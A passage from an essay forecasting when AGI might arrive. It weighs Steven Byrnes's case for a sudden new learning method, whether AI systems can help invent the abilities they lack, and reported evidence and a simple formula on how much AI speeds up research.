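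| Over twenty years | 14% | 34% |

If we don't know how hard the idea is, a forecast should give more probability to both a short wait and a very long one. Alexander's forecast is similarly spread out, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. One of his reasons for later dates is that AI might need a kind of continual learning or memory that notes can't replace. His main reason for dates after 2045 is that he may be fundamentally wrong about everything.

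Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, makes the best-known case for a short wait. In his 2025 essay "Foom & Doom" he agrees with the sceptics that language models won't become AGI and that AGI will take a different approach, closer to how the brain learns. But he thinks the core of this approach is fairly simple and could go from obscurity to superhuman ability within about two years, perhaps with modest computing power. If so, AGI might arrive with little warning, and trends in language models wouldn't help predict it.

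The human genome is too small to contain a trained brain, which makes it more plausible that the brain's learning method is compact. Developers already have enormous data centres and huge collections of text and video, so they could test a good idea at full scale soon after finding it. AI has also changed fairly quickly before. In December 2023, Patel's sceptic said nobody had shown how to increase a model's underlying abilities through reinforcement learning. A year later, OpenAI's o3, which was trained this way, made its big jump on ARC-AGI-1.

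That example doesn't fully support Byrnes, because o3 improved on an existing language model and didn't need a new foundation. New foundations have usually taken longer. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer was invented, and neural networks had been around for more than half a century before they became the leading approach to AI. A compact method may also need long training, since a brain takes years to become useful even with an excellent learning procedure. Byrnes could reply that a computer can do those years of learning much faster. So two years from obscurity to superhuman ability is possible but seems quick. His more important point for forecasts is that someone can believe an idea is missing without believing AGI is distant.

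### Can AI systems find what they lack?

How quickly new ideas arrive may itself depend on AI. The RAND review describes a strong version of the sceptical view, in which current systems fall short of AGI and also cannot invent the designs that would get there. If this is right, people will have to invent those designs themselves.

However, an AI system could help invent an ability it lacks. A system that forgets everything at the end of a session could still propose a method for continual learning, run the experiment and write up the result. The problem is more serious if the systems lack an ability that research depends on, such as judging ideas. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested judged ideas badly, and a system with that weakness might find the missing idea and discard it. People could still pick out good ideas that the system discards, so AI may help most where human researchers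 choose what to pursue.

Older evidence on how much AI speeds up research is mixed. In 2024, AI agents did better than human experts on research engineering tasks when both had little time, but the humans made better use of extra hours. In an experiment with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. This is a good reason to distrust researchers' own impressions of how much AI helps them.

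By 2026 AI companies were using their own models heavily, yet in September Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. These two facts are compatible. If AI makes a share p of the work k times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

If AI does half the work of research ten times as fast, research as a whole goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if that half took no time, research would go only twice as fast. The other half includes choosing questions, waiting for large training runs and judging results.

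Anthropic's finding may already be out of date. In November METR published a report from inside the company, and several forecasters shortened their timelines in response. Paul Christiano, who had argued in 2018 that AI would speed up its own development gradually, now expects very rapid progress very soon, according to thezvi. thezvi also thinks many of these forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, because the report confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about themselves. *2027*, therandomarchivist's personal blog, reports that OpenAI now rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework defined "High" as helping its researchers about as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Such an assistant could greatly speed up experiments without supplying the idea behind them.

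Mathematics offers more direct evidence that AI can help produce important new ideas. Thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that Anthropic has used Claude to shorten the proof in Lean from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If experts confirm this, it will be hard to argue that such systems can't contribute to conceptual breakthroughs. But a new learning method is harder to check than a proof. Researchers have to train a model with it, possibly a very large one, and then decide whether a disappointing result means the idea is bad or that they haven't yet made it work.

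In the worked example, AI that doubled the rate of new ideas from 0.1 to 0.2 a year would raise the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 from 43% to 53%. The doubling would have to start immediately, because an increase in 2029 would leave only a year for it to have an effect. AI that sped up only the programming would raise the chance much less if progress depends mainly on someone recognising which idea is worth pursuing.
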